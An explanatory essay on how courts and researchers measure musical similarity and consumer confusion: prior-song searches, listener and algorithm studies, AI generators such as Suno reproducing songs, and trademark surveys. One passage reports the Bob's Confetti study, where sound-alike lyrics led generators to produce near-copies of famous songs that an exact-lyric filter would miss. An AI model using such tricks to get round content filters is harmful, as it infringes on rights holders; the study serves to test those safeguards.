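Chokri's lawyers also argued that Sheeran had a habit of copying, and pointed to likenesses between other Sheeran songs and older ones. The argument has support in a 1970 ruling by Lord Denning, who said that one likeness might be a coincidence but four were very unlikely to be. That reasoning holds if someone examines four songs and finds four likenesses, but it is much weaker if they search a prolific writer's whole output and report the four best matches. Zacaroli made a similar point about two of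 the songs, saying that so many songs use the minor pentatonic scale that a close search will find superficial likenesses between parts of many of them.

One of the other examples, "Photograph", was closer. Sheeran and a co-writer had settled an American claim over the song for $5.4 million and 35 percent of its publishing income. Zacaroli considered the settlement a sensible response to the risk of a US jury trial and did not decide whether they had copied subconsciously.

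### Chords that anyone may use

The same kind of search can also show that nobody owns the shared material. In the New York case over Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud", the plaintiff was an investment firm that owned one-ninth of the royalties from Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On". The firm conceded that nobody owns the song's four-chord progression, but claimed that Gaye's co-writer, Ed Townsend, had combined it with an original rhythm, in which two of the chord changes come slightly ahead of the beat.

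Lawrence Ferrara, a New York University musicologist working for Sheeran, found the same combination in two earlier songs, "Georgy Girl" and "Since I Lost My Baby". The firm's expert, John Covach, replied that the best-known recordings of those songs don't have it. Judge Park (2024), in *Structured Asset Sales, LLC v. Sheeran*, held that this made no difference. A recording's fame would matter if Sheeran were arguing that both writers had borrowed from it, since they would need to have heard it. Here the older songs were evidence only that the combination was standard, and an obscure recording is as good evidence of that as a famous one.

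Covach also worked out a bass line from the chords in the sheet music on file at the Copyright Office, and it matched both recordings. The trial judge excluded this because the sheet music contains no bass line. Park added that if the line was as obvious as Covach said, it contributed nothing original.

Courts call this step filtering out unprotected elements, and it can go too far because almost any song breaks down into parts that nobody owns. Park accepted that an original combination of such parts can be protected, and declined to adopt the trial judge's view that two common elements are too few to qualify. Two earlier songs with the same combination show that it is not new, but they are weak evidence of how common it is. The evidence was better in an earlier case that Park cited, where the defendants found more than 30 contemporary American pop songs containing the lyric "holla back".

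### Two experts who did not search

In 2025 a judge in Los Angeles excluded two musicologists largely because they had not looked at earlier songs. Andy Stone, who performs as Vince Vance, and Troy Powers had released a country song called "All I Want for Christmas Is You" in 1989, five years before Mariah Carey's hit of the same name. CBS News' *Mariah Carey didn't steal holiday megahit* put their claim at $20 million.

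*Stone v. Carey* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Central District of California, describes both reports in detail. Robert Fink, of UCLA, submitted six paragraphs that he called preliminary. He matched four pitches in the two title phrases and ignored their rhythms, which he later admitted were different. Matthew Sakakeeny, of Tulane, estimated that Carey's song had copied or modified half of the earlier song's lyrics, but he had counted "silver bells" and "sleigh rides" in one song as matching "sleigh bells" in the other. Both men relied on features they admitted were common. The judge quoted an older ruling that called lists of similarities "inherently subjective and unreliable".

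Ferrara was also an expert for Carey. He checked 38 earlier Christmas songs and found at least 19 with the same lyrical idea. An English professor, Nathaniel Lewis, found 12 pre-1989 works that used the title phrase or something very close to it. The other side had no admissible evidence, so the judge ended the case before trial.

The exclusions look right, but they do not show that Ferrara's method is accurate. The judge admitted his work because it followed the steps of the Ninth Circuit's expert test, and did not ask how often musicologists who follow those steps reach the wrong answer.

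### Who chooses the earlier songs

These cases support the rule that a likeness between two works counts as evidence only if someone has also looked for the same likeness in other works. In practice the parties run that search. Ferrara and Ricigliano worked for the side that gained from finding earlier songs, while Fink worked for the side that gained from not finding them and explained that nobody had asked him for a full report. Ferrara's 19 out of 38 would be a base rate only if he had chosen the 38 songs without regard to their lyrics.

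The parties also choose what counts as a match after they have studied the songs, so each side can pick a definition that suits its case and still report the result truthfully. The search found no match for "Shape of You" if a match must have the same doubled notes in one bar, with the same vocal sound and harmonies. There are countless matches if a match only has to be a tune that moves mostly among those four notes.

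A court could appoint a neutral musicologist to define a match in writing, search a fixed catalogue and report both the number of songs searched and the number that matched. The match rate would still depend on the catalogue. The phrase "underneath the Christmas tree" is rare among all songs but common among Christmas songs, which are the fairer comparison for someone writing a Christmas song. When the right catalogue is less obvious, as with a dance-pop hit that borrows from rhythm and blues, the expert should report the rate for each plausible one.

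## Forty decided music cases, judged again by listeners and algorithms

When a witness counts matching notes, as Arrand Parsons did for Ronald Selle, the court doesn't learn how often that method is wrong. Some researchers have tried to find out by having listeners or software compare the songs from decided cases again, then counting how often the result agrees with the court's. Yuan, Cronin and colleagues (2023) used both listeners and software in *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases*.

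The cases come from the Music Copyright Infringement Resource, an online archive run by Charles Cronin that held 301 cases in October 2021. The researchers kept the 40 that depended on similarity, had a final outcome and had complete recordings of both songs. The outcomes date from 1915 to 2018. Thirty of the cases are from the United States, three from Japan, two each from Britain and China, and one each from Australia, New Zealand and Taiwan. The outcome was infringement in 18 and no infringement in 22. The researchers left out disputes over sampling and over whether copyright protected the shared material, so the results have little bearing on cases like the one over Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud".

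For each pair they cut out the disputed passages, which averaged 25 seconds, and made three versions:

- **Full audio:** the passages as recorded.
- **Melody only:** a transcription of each tune, played on a synthetic piano. Both tunes were in C and at the same tempo, with a metronome ticking.
- **Lyrics only:** the words as text on a screen. Six cases involved instrumental music, so this version covered 34 pairs.

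The melody version is close to the neutral recording that Lund's experiment suggests courts should use.

Fifty-one people took part online. Twenty-eight judged the full audio, and the other 23 judged the melodies and the lyrics, so nobody encountered the same tune or words twice. Participants first read instructions that Lund had adapted from those given to real juries. They then rated each pair's similarity on a five-point scale and said whether the later song infringed. The melody version did not produce the best agreement with the courts, though the researchers had expected it to because judges have traditionally treated melody as the most important part of a song.

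### Two accuracy figures

Individual listeners agreed with the courts 57.9 percent of the time when they heard the full audio, 57.5 percent when they heard only the melodies and 51.5 percent when they read only the lyrics. These results are poor, because answering "no infringement" for all 40 pairs would have matched the courts on 22 of them, or 55 percent. Participants leaned towards that answer, and they agreed with the courts much more often on the non-infringing pairs than on the infringing ones.

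The study also found 83 percent accuracy when the researchers pooled the listeners' answers. They averaged the similarity ratings that the 28 full-audio listeners gave each pair, then found the cut-off that best separated the infringing pairs from the rest. That cut-off classified 33 of the 40 pairs correctly.

Both figures can be true of the same listeners. Suppose 10 of 28 people find infringement in one pair of songs, and so did the court. In another pair, 3 of 28 find infringement, and the court found none. Only 62.5 percent of these individual answers match the court, because most people disagreed with it about the first pair. But a rule that treats any pair with more than six votes as infringing matches the court on both. The participants were fairly good at sensing which pairs were more alike, but bad at deciding how much similarity amounts to infringement.

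The study also measured how often a randomly chosen infringing pair had a higher average rating than a randomly chosen non-infringing pair, which requires no cut-off. Guessing would give 50 percent. The figure was more than 70 percent for full audio and for melodies, and less than 50 percent for lyrics.

The lower figure is more relevant to trials because a juror, like an individual listener, hears one pair and must decide whether the two works are too similar, without ratings of 39 other pairs for comparison. Unlike the participants, though, jurors also hear evidence about access and discuss the case with one another. The 83 percent figure is also inflated because the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing the outcomes of the same 40 cases, and the best of about 40 possible cut-offs will look accurate partly by luck.

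Yuan, Oishi and colleagues (2020) also ran a smaller pilot study, reported in *Perceptual Vs. Automated Judgements of Music Copyright Infringement*, in which 20 people judged 17 cases and matched the courts 50 to 60 percent of the time. The pilot included random pairs as foils, each combining songs from two different disputes, and people judged nearly all of these correctly. This suggests that the listeners could tell unrelated songs from similar ones and had trouble only with pairs that someone had thought worth a lawsuit. The researchers dropped the random pairs from the larger study because they doubled its length.

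### Percent melodic identity

The researchers also ran two algorithms on the same 40 cases. The better of them produces a score called percent melodic identity, in five steps:

1. Write out both melodies and move them into the same key.
2. Drop the rhythm, so that every note counts as equally long.
3. Align the two sequences of notes, leaving a gap where one melody has a note that the other lacks. The alignment method is one that biologists developed for comparing proteins.
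4. Count the positions where the notes are identical.
5. Divide that count by the average length of the two melodies, and multiply by 100.

Here are two invented melodies, of 10 and 12 notes, after alignment:

| | | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier song** | C | D | E | – | G | E | D | C | D | E | – | C |
| **Later song** | C | D | E | A | G | E | F | C | D | G | A | D |

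Seven positions match: the first three, the fifth and sixth, and the eighth and ninth. The average length is 11 notes, so the score is 7 divided by 11, or 63.6 percent.

A cut-off of 44.6 percent worked best on the 40 cases. It matched the court on 14 of the 18 infringing pairs and 16 of the 22 others, or 30 cases in all. The score's correlation with listeners' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.77 for those who heard only the melody and 0.41 for those who heard the full audio.

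The second algorithm, from an open-source library called Musly, compares the overall sound of two recordings, mainly their tone colour. With the best cut-off, it matched the court's decision in 27 of 40 cases. But its scores barely correlated (0.07) with how similar the full-audio listeners found the songs. An algorithm can therefore agree with courts fairly often without measuring perceptual similarity, so agreement with verdicts doesn't prove that a measure is valid.

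Yuan and colleagues concluded that human ratings of the full audio best predicted the outcomes, but the ratings matched only three more of the 40 decisions than percent melodic identity did. When the researchers put the ratings and both algorithms into one statistical model, the three contributed about equally.

Percent melodic identity leaves out rhythm and harmony, which McBrearty (2023) criticises from a forensic musicologist's standpoint in *Are computers really better at judging copyright infringement cases than humans?* He compares the "signature phrases" of "Got to Give It Up" and "Blurred Lines", which Judith Finell matched at the trial. Gaye's phrase sits over the home chord and sounds settled, while the "Blurred Lines" phrase sits over a chord that pulls towards the chorus. On his account, two notes with the same pitch can serve opposite functions but are still scored as identical.

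His objection does little to undermine the score in this case, because the two phrases scored only 45 percent, almost exactly at the cut-off. Yuan and colleagues calculated that about one in five pairs of random melodies built from the same scales would score at least that high. Chance alone therefore produces such a score fairly often when the phrases are this short. McBrearty misread the calculation as meaning that any two twelve-note tunes from one scale are about half the same.

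The score also depends on which passage is compared. When Savage, Cronin and colleagues (2018) applied the method to these two songs in *Quantitative Evaluation of Music Copyright Infringement*, they found substantial similarity in the signature phrase but not across the whole songs. A party who can choose the passage can therefore influence the score considerably.

The method also ignores how common a phrase is. A run up the first notes of a scale counts as much as an intricate passage that no other song contains. On Parsons's count of 24 matching notes in melodies of 34 and 40, Selle's song would score about 65 percent against "How Deep Is Your Love", well above the cut-off. Like Parsons's testimony, that score leaves open whether the matching phrases are common in other songs.

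### Why the earlier algorithms looked better

Some earlier results were better. Yuan and colleagues report that the algorithm in Müllensiefen and Pendzich's *Court decisions on music plagiarism and the predictive value of similarity algorithms* (2009) matched the court in 18 of 20 cases. It compares the steps between successive notes, so the key makes no difference, and weights them by how common they are in a collection of 14,063 pop songs. This does systematically what musicologists do by hand when they search for earlier songs, with the advantage that neither party chooses the songs. Savage and colleagues tested percent melodic identity, which uses no such collection, on the same 20 cases. With 50 percent as the dividing line, it matched the court in 16.

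Malandrino and colleagues (2022), in *An adaptive meta-heuristic for music plagiarism detection based on text similarity and clustering*, tested a range of algorithms on 50 well-known plagiarism cases about melody. Yuan and colleagues report that some of the algorithms predicted 88 to 90 percent of the decisions. The software also helped people judge six of the cases.

The drop to 75 percent came partly from the mix of cases. The early samples contained only disputes about melody, which suited an algorithm that compares only melodies. The 40 cases also include disputes about lyrics, rhythm and instrumental sound. One concerned a drum pattern in an advertisement for the drug Celebrex, so there was no melody to compare.

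Small samples also explain some of it. A method that is right 75 percent of the time will, by luck, get at least 16 of 20 cases right about two times in five, and at least 18 right about one time in eleven.

The samples also differed in how easy the outcomes were to guess. In Savage and colleagues' sample, 13 of the 20 cases were non-infringing, so always answering "no infringement" would have scored 65 percent. The last column below shows how many cases the best such constant answer would match.

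| Study | Method | Cases | Matched the outcome | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müllensiefen and Pendzich | Note steps weighted by rarity | 20 | 18 | 13 |
| Savage and colleagues | Percent melodic identity | 20 | 16 | 13 |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2020 | Percent melodic identity | 17 | 12 | 9 |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2023 | Percent melodic identity | 40 | 30 | 22 |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2023 | Musly audio software | 40 | 27 | 22 |
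| Yuan and colleagues, 2023 | Pooled listener ratings | 40 | 33 | 22 |

Percent melodic identity did better than always giving the same answer, by 15 percentage points on the 20 older cases and by 20 points on the wider sample of 40, so its advantage did not shrink.

However, the 20 points depend on a cut-off that the researchers fitted to those 40 cases. They report that the method matches the decisions in 27 of the 40 cases with the 50 percent cut-off from 2018, and in 28 with the 46.8 percent cut-off from their own earlier pilot. The pilot cut-off allows a nearly fair test, because the researchers set it using 17 of the cases and the other 23 were new to it. The method had matched 12 of the 17. If the scores for those cases stayed the same, it matched 16 of the 23 new ones, or 70 percent. Answering "no infringement" every time would have matched 14 of the 23.

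The same arithmetic for Musly gives 12 correct out of the 23 new cases, worse than the constant answer. Musly adjusts each score to the other songs in the collection, so its old scores may have shifted. The most realistic estimate here is that percent melodic identity adds two correct answers out of 23, which could easily be luck.

### What the verdicts can and cannot stand for

All of these studies use the outcomes of legal disputes as ground truth. McBrearty asks whether verdicts are "right by definition" and says an algorithm should earn a point for disagreeing with the "Blurred Lines" jury. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the problem with treating outcomes as ground truth and illustrate it with the same case.

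Even a correct verdict may depend on something other than similarity. Selle lost largely because he could not show that the Bee Gees had heard his song, and comparing the notes cannot show whether they had. Savage and colleagues attributed all four of their misses to such factors. In one, the record company that owned an old John Fogerty song accused him of copying it in a new one. The jury found for Fogerty, so an algorithm that called the two songs similar would count as wrong.

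The sample is also skewed toward close cases, because parties usually settle or drop the clear ones. One exception is a 2018 Japanese dispute over two choruses whose melodies matched note for note. It never reached a ruling, but the researchers counted it as infringement because the songwriter's publisher apologised and fired him. Listeners and algorithms would all have scored higher with more cases like it. Accuracy on close cases is therefore a poor guide to how well the same methods would sort ordinary pairs of songs, most of which are unrelated.

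People and software disagreed most about George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord". The judge decided that Harrison had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine". More than half the notes match, but participants who heard the recordings rated the songs below 2 out of 5 for similarity. The arrangement seems to have hidden the shared tune. In the "Blurred Lines" trial, the worry was the reverse, that similar arrangements would make different tunes sound alike.

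On average, though, full audio predicted the outcomes best. This is not a good reason to play recordings to juries if the judges and jurors in the old cases had also heard them. The participants might then have agreed with the judges and jurors because the same irrelevant features swayed both groups.

Of the 51 participants, 48 were native speakers of Chinese and only one was a native speaker of English, while most of the songs were in English. Nearly all the participants spoke English, but the chance-level result for lyrics may not hold for American jurors. The 11 participants with more than two years of musical experience did about as well as the others, though that group is too small to show that training makes no difference.

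Yuan and colleagues mistakenly write in their discussion that courts found infringement in slightly over half of the cases. That was true of the pilot (9 of 17) but not of the larger study (18 of 40). So when the participants leaned towards "no infringement", they favoured the more common outcome.

Instead of relying on verdicts, the researchers suggest building pairs of songs with a known amount of copying, for example from cover versions or by altering songs step by step. Such pairs would give ground truth for whether one song came from another and how much of it was taken.

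### Measuring copying in AI-generated songs

Researchers studying AI music generators have begun to test similarity measures against known answers. Batlle-Roca, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing Data Replication in Music Generation with Music Similarity Metrics on Raw Audio*, made synthetic samples that contained a known share of another piece and ran five similarity measures on them. Their method detected exact copying once the copied share passed about 10 percent. The test did not cover other kinds of copying, such as a generator reproducing a famous tune with new instruments.

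*Bob's Confetti* (Roh, Novack and colleagues, 2025) tested that looser kind of copying. The researchers replaced well-known lyrics with phrases that sound alike but mean something else, so that "mom's spaghetti", from Eminem's "Lose Yourself", became "Bob's confetti". When they gave the altered lyrics to Suno and to an openly available model called YuE, the resulting songs were very similar to the originals in melody, rhythm and voice. They measured the similarity with several automated metrics. Musly's record is a reason to check such scores against listeners' judgments and against the scores of unrelated songs in the same genre. Still, the result suggests that a filter that looks only for exact lyrics will miss some attempts to get a copy.

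Rights holders have used simpler demonstrations in court. In June 2024 the major record labels sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York. They prompted each service with descriptions of famous recordings, sometimes adding the lyrics, and printed transcriptions of the results beside the originals. The examples included Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" for Suno and Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You" for Udio. US law lets people imitate the sound of a recording, so the labels offered these similarities mainly as evidence that the companies had copied the recordings to train their systems.

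That inference now matters less against Suno, because the company has admitted much of what the likenesses were meant to prove. According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno admitted that it built its models from millions of recordings and took training audio from YouTube. Suno's main defence is fair use, a US exception to copyright.

The American cases are still going on. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno the following month. In September 2026 Universal and Sony filed a second suit against Suno, over 60,202 more recordings. They argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train its newer v6 models on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). On 30 October Suno asked the court to pause that suit until there is a ruling on fair use in the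 first (PayAuthors, 2026, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*). In New York, Sony filed a second suit against an AI music company in July, after a judge refused to let it expand the first (Law360, *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*).

Musicians have brought a separate class action in Massachusetts over their voices and identities. The new plaintiffs include The Chicks (Houghton, 2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*).

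### GEMA's 338 prompts

The most detailed evidence about outputs comes from Germany. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued Suno in January 2025 over six songs: "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA limited the case to six songs to keep the burden of evidence manageable, according to Complete Music Update's *Songwriter AI victory in Europe as GEMA beats Suno in copyright lawsuit*. On 31 July 2026 a court in Munich ruled largely in its favour.

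The judgment, LG München I (2026), describes how GEMA produced the evidence. Its staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics of each song, its title and a short description of its style, such as "Schlager" (German pop) or "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. Then they repeated the same prompt many times:

| Song | Identical prompts |
|---|---|
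| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 |
| "Forever Young" | 12 |
| "Rasputin" | 8 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | 4 |

That makes 338 prompts, and Suno generates two recordings for each. GEMA said the other prompts had also led to infringing results, and that for each song it had submitted the recording that showed the infringement most strikingly.

Suno argued that the lyrics caused the likeness, because their syllable count, stresses and even punctuation dictate a song's rhythm and the outline of its melody. It added that typing in someone else's lyrics is not a normal use of the product. GEMA replied that lyrics determine only which syllables are stressed, and that users often paste in existing ones. The court sided with GEMA. It inferred from the likeness that the model had memorised the songs, and ruled out chance because the matches were so long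 and complex, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. Nobody disputed that the six songs were in the training data.

The judges compared the music themselves. They refused Suno's requests for expert evidence and counted themselves both as average listeners and as listeners reasonably familiar with music, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*. They examined details such as bass figures and upbeats, and decided that small changes, such as a minor sixth in place of a major sixth, did not stop a listener from hearing the original. An appeals court can check these written reasons, but the judges' error rate as listeners is no better known than a jury's.

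Choosing the most striking recording is the weakest part of GEMA's method. Suppose an unrelated tune had a 1 in 100 chance of reaching some level of likeness. The best of 352 recordings, from 176 prompts, would then reach it about 97 percent of the time, while the best of the 8 recordings for "Mambo No. 5" would reach it only about 8 percent of the time. So the songs that took few prompts are better evidence, unless the others match so closely that the chance of an unrelated tune doing the same is far below 1 in 100. That is probably true of long matches, and the court's conclusion that the songs came from the training data looks sound.

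How often Suno copies is much less clear. The rate was 1 in 352 if only the submitted version of "Atemlos" was too close to the original, and higher, possibly much higher, if GEMA is right that other versions infringed too. The court did not need to settle this, because it reasoned that a service with 2.21 million visitors in one month would significantly affect the market even if only every 176th prompt produced a substantially similar song. But the judges rejected a claim that Suno had made the songs available on demand, since someone who may need 176 attempts cannot get a song whenever they choose.

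GEMA or the court could have tested Suno's argument about lyrics by giving the same lyrics and style descriptions to several songwriters who did not know the originals, or to a generator trained without them. If the resulting melodies had also resembled "Forever Young", the lyrics would explain much of the similarity. Scoring all 676 recordings by percent melodic identity or with a listening panel would have shown how typical the six submitted ones were.

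The judgment was not final when the court issued it, and Morrison Foerster expects the finding that GEMA's prompts did not steer the results to be a focus of any appeal.

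## The Eveready and Squirt surveys of trademark confusion

The Munich judges who compared Suno's songs with the originals treated themselves as average listeners. In American trademark cases, the parties can survey a sample of shoppers instead. According to the survey chapter in the National Academies' handbook for judges, courts in the early 1960s were unsure about such surveys, partly because the people interviewed do not testify, but they are now common evidence on likelihood of confusion. English judges, applying the "average consumer" test, rely on surveys much less.

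Two formats dominate, and trademark lawyers call them Eveready and Squirt after the cases that made them standard.

### Eveready: one product, and who makes it

Union Carbide sold batteries, flashlights and small bulbs under the name Eveready, and by the late 1960s it was selling more than $100 million worth a year. Around 1970 an unrelated Chicago importer, Ever-Ready Incorporated, began selling reading lamps and miniature bulbs marked "Ever-Ready". Union Carbide sued and hired a market researcher, Thomas Fitzpatrick, to run two surveys. Interviewers screened out people who worked in the lamp or bulb business, then showed 1,009 people a picture of the lamp. The Seventh Circuit's *Union Carbide Corporation v. Ever-Ready Incorporated* (1976), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Chicago, sets out the questions:

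1. "Who do you think puts out the lamp shown here?"
2. "What makes you think so?"
3. What other products does the same company put out?

Another 1,014 people saw the bulbs in their packaging and answered the same questions, plus one about whether they had seen the company's advertising.

Only 6 people in the lamp survey and 13 in the bulb survey named Union Carbide, but 551 and 545 named batteries, flashlights or other Union Carbide products. The appeals court counted this second group as confused too, which put the total at 55 percent in each survey. A buyer who thinks one company makes both the batteries and the lamp is confused, even without knowing the company's name.

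The trial judge in *Union Carbide Corporation v. Ever-Ready Inc* (Northern District of Illinois, 1975) had given the same surveys "little, if any, weight". About 600 people in the bulb survey said that "Ever-Ready" made the bulbs because the pack said so, and the judge thought this showed only that they could read. Another 179 said they did not know who made the bulbs, but 48 of them then answered "batteries" or "flashlights" to the last question, and the judge thought the question had suggested the answer. The advertising question was also slanted, because Union Carbide had spent more than $50 million on advertising and the importer almost nothing.

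The appeals court agreed about the advertising question and discounted the 57 people who had counted as confused only because of it. It thought the rest of the evidence was sound and overturned the ruling, adding that it would have hesitated to do so without the surveys. The 48 doubtful answers make little difference, because without them 510 of 1,014 people, or 50 percent, still count as confused.

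The definition of confusion matters much more. Ever-Ready's lawyers argued that 977 of the 1,014 respondents were not confused, because they had named "Ever-Ready", named some other company or said they did not know. That left about 4 percent confused, whereas Union Carbide counted 61 percent from the same answers.

Some people might have said "flashlights" about any small lamp, because a company that makes reading lamps could easily make flashlights too, and neither court knew how many. The importer already sold some flashlights as Lumijet, so Fitzpatrick could have shown a second group the same lamp with that name on it. If 10 percent of that group had mentioned batteries or flashlights, the net figure would have been 45 points, which is still very high.

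Even with this control, the survey could have counted association as confusion. The words "Ever-Ready" on a lamp can remind people of the battery brand without making them believe that the battery company makes the lamp. If asked to name another product from the same company, they might say "batteries" because the word has come to mind.

### Squirt: two brands, and whether they share a maker

Squirt, a grapefruit soda, had been on sale for about forty years when Seven-Up launched a lemonade called Quirst in 1978. Seven-Up said its advertising agency had made the name from "quench thirst". SquirtCo saw an anagram of its own brand and sued. *Squirtco v. Seven-Up Company* (1980), decided by the Eighth Circuit appeals court, describes two surveys that SquirtCo commissioned, both of women aged 25 and over.

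In Chicago, where Quirst was not yet on sale, interviewers played four radio advertisements, for Squirt, Quirst, Lysol disinfectant and Kraft cheese. They then asked listeners whether Squirt and Quirst were "put out by the same company or by different companies", and why they thought so. In Phoenix, where Quirst had been on sale for six weeks, interviewers asked soft drink buyers the same questions without playing the advertisements.

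| Answer | Chicago | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 51 (34%) | 110 (23%) |
| Different companies | 84 (55%) | 161 (34%) |
| Don't know | 17 (11%) | 205 (43%) |
| Total | 152 | 476 |

The figure was lower in Phoenix than in Chicago because more women there answered "don't know". Among the women who gave an opinion, 38 percent in Chicago and 41 percent in Phoenix said "same company". The lower figure therefore doesn't support Seven-Up's argument that shoppers were learning to tell the brands apart.

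The trial judge, who sat without a jury, counted the Phoenix answers again using the reasons people gave. The judge started with 61 women who had said "same company" and given a confused reason, then added 53 who had said "different companies" but whose reasons also seemed confused. The total was 114 of 476, or 24 percent, which the court rounded up to 25. Seven-Up objected that the judge was adding favourable answers to unfavourable ones. The objection has some force, because people are poor at identifying what led them to an answer (see the survey chapter), so their stated reasons are a weak basis for overruling their answers.

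Seven-Up had run its own test in Phoenix. Researchers asked shoppers who had used coupons for soft drinks to say, without looking, which brand they had bought. Of the 70 who said Squirt, 3 (4.3 percent) had Quirst. Another 2 had Sprite, so Quirst caused barely more mistakes than an established rival, though the numbers are too small to show much. The test also measured only whether shoppers knew which brand they had bought. A shopper could know she had bought Quirst and still believe that Squirt's maker produced it.

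The trial judge banned the name, and the Eighth Circuit upheld the ban because the findings had enough support. The court added that it was "quite possible that we would have reached a different conclusion" if it had decided the case afresh.

### Which format suits which products

The Eveready format works well when the older brand is famous, because respondents have to name it or its other products from memory. It can badly understate confusion about a small brand. If 2 percent of shoppers have heard of a local brewery, no more than about 2 percent can mistake a new beer for one of its products, even though most of the brewery's own customers might. The format can also overstate confusion, because people who don't know who makes a product often guess the market leader.

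The Squirt format suits brands that buyers see close together, such as two drinks on one shelf or two results on a search page. The interviewer introduces both brands, so respondents don't need to know the older one beforehand. But asking whether two names belong to the same company suggests that they might, which can prompt people who had never connected them to look for a link. If the products are sold in different kinds of shop, buyers may never compare them outside the survey.

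The Squirt format therefore tends to help the owner of a little-known brand, while the Eveready format tends to help the accused company. Playing "I Run" and asking listeners who is singing would be an Eveready question. Playing a Jorja Smith song first, then "I Run", and asking whether the singers are the same would be a Squirt question.

Confusion can also run in reverse, when a large newcomer uses a small company's brand and shoppers think the small company is the imitator or a branch of the large one. An expert can test for this by showing people the small company's product and asking who makes it.

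### Population, exposure and questions

A survey today needs more care than the Eveready and Squirt surveys received. The expert must first choose the right people, usually those who might buy the newer product. The survey chapter describes a 2004 case about the Hooters restaurant chain in which the survey included no women, although they were nearly a third of its customers. In another example, a shoe company that interviewed people at running events would overstate how many buyers recognise its design. The screening questions should not reveal the disputed brand. An expert can ask which orange juices people have bought lately and include an invented brand to catch those who claim to have bought everything.

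Respondents should see or hear the product roughly as a buyer would. SquirtCo's surveys used sound alone, and Seven-Up objected that people choose soft drinks by sight. A New York judge accepted a telephone survey about a restaurant called McBagel's because the restaurant had advertised on the radio.

The most realistic method is to watch people shop. In a dispute between two salsa brands, La Victoria's Salsa Suprema and a rival called La Supremo or La Suprema (accounts differ), interviewers stopped shoppers at three grocery stores around Seattle and offered them $2 to buy one of the two products by name. Quimbee's case summary, *La Victoria Foods v. Curtice-Burns*, puts the confusion rate at 11.9 percent. *From scanner to court* (Zhang, Good and colleagues, 2023) reports that courts see few such direct tests. The tests vary widely, with no standard version, and a wrong purchase reveals little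 about which feature of the package caused it.

The questions come next, open ones before closed ones, because a list of answers can suggest an idea that people would not have had. The survey chapter cites a study that asked what children most need to learn to prepare for life. When "to think for themselves" was on a list of five options, 62 percent chose it, but only 5 percent gave that answer without a list. Yes-or-no questions are also biased because some people agree with whatever the question asserts, which inflates agreement by about 10 percent. Offering "don't know" reduces guessing, but it also lets less motivated people avoid answering.

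Answer order can also matter, because people who hear the options read aloud are slightly more likely to pick the last one. SquirtCo's interviewers always put "different companies" last, so any such effect would have helped Seven-Up.

### Choosing the control

The expert then assigns people at random to see either the disputed product or a control. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so guessing, habit and badly worded questions should affect both about equally. The original Eveready and Squirt surveys had no control group. SquirtCo's interviewers played advertisements for Lysol and Kraft, but they never asked whether Squirt and Kraft came from the same company, so there was no baseline. Courts now often expect a control, and in 2021 a federal judge in Colorado excluded a survey for lacking one.

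A survey's result can depend on the choice of control. Suppose an expert shows 200 shoppers the Quirst can, and 31 percent say that Squirt's maker produces it. The table gives invented results for three possible controls, each of which is the same lemonade in the same can under a different name.

| Control name | What it shares with "Squirt" | Confused by the control | Net confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
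| Sunrise | first letter only | 5% | 26 points |
| Quench | "qu" sound | 12% | 19 points |
| Squist | almost everything | 27% | 4 points |

SquirtCo's lawyers would prefer Sunrise as the control, and Seven-Up's would prefer Squist. Squist is a bad control because it keeps the feature SquirtCo is complaining about. Choosing between Sunrise and Quench is harder. Since the control should drop only what may infringe, the expert has to decide whether anyone may use a name that starts with "qu" and suggests thirst. That is a legal question, like deciding which parts of a song nobody owns, and the two sides often disagree about it.

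A poorly chosen control can hide confusion or exaggerate it, and both problems have come up in court. In a 1995 publishing case, the judge thought the control was "arguably more infringing than" the accused product, which would have hidden real confusion. In a case about a football team that wanted to call itself the Baltimore Colts, the court noted that the control name, Baltimore Horses, was less attractive. People might connect a name with professional football simply because it is attractive, which would make the disputed name look more confusing than it was.

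Using several controls is a good way to limit argument over which one to use, because the court would not need to choose between Sunrise and Quench if both gave nearly the same net figure. The correction for the control group can also be large. In one 2009 case over protein drinks, 51.9 percent of the test group and 26.5 percent of the control group gave the confused answer, so about half of the apparent confusion did not come from the disputed features.

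### The margin around a net figure

Take the Quench control, with 200 people in each group. In the test group 62 people (31 percent) are confused, and in the control group 24 (12 percent) are, so net confusion is 19 points. Each group is only a sample, and another 400 shoppers would give a somewhat different answer. To work out how different, the expert calculates:

1. the variance of the test result: 0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 200 = 0.00107
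2. the variance of the control result: 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200 = 0.00053
3. the standard error of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of these two: √0.0016 = 0.04, or 4 points
4. the margin of error, which is 1.96 times the standard error: about 8 points

The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from about 11 to 27 points. If researchers repeated the survey many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true difference. This interval is well above zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the groups. But the survey is too imprecise to show whether the true difference is nearer one shopper in nine or one in four.

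Quadrupling the sample to 800 people in each group would only halve the margin of error, narrowing the interval to about 15 to 23 points.

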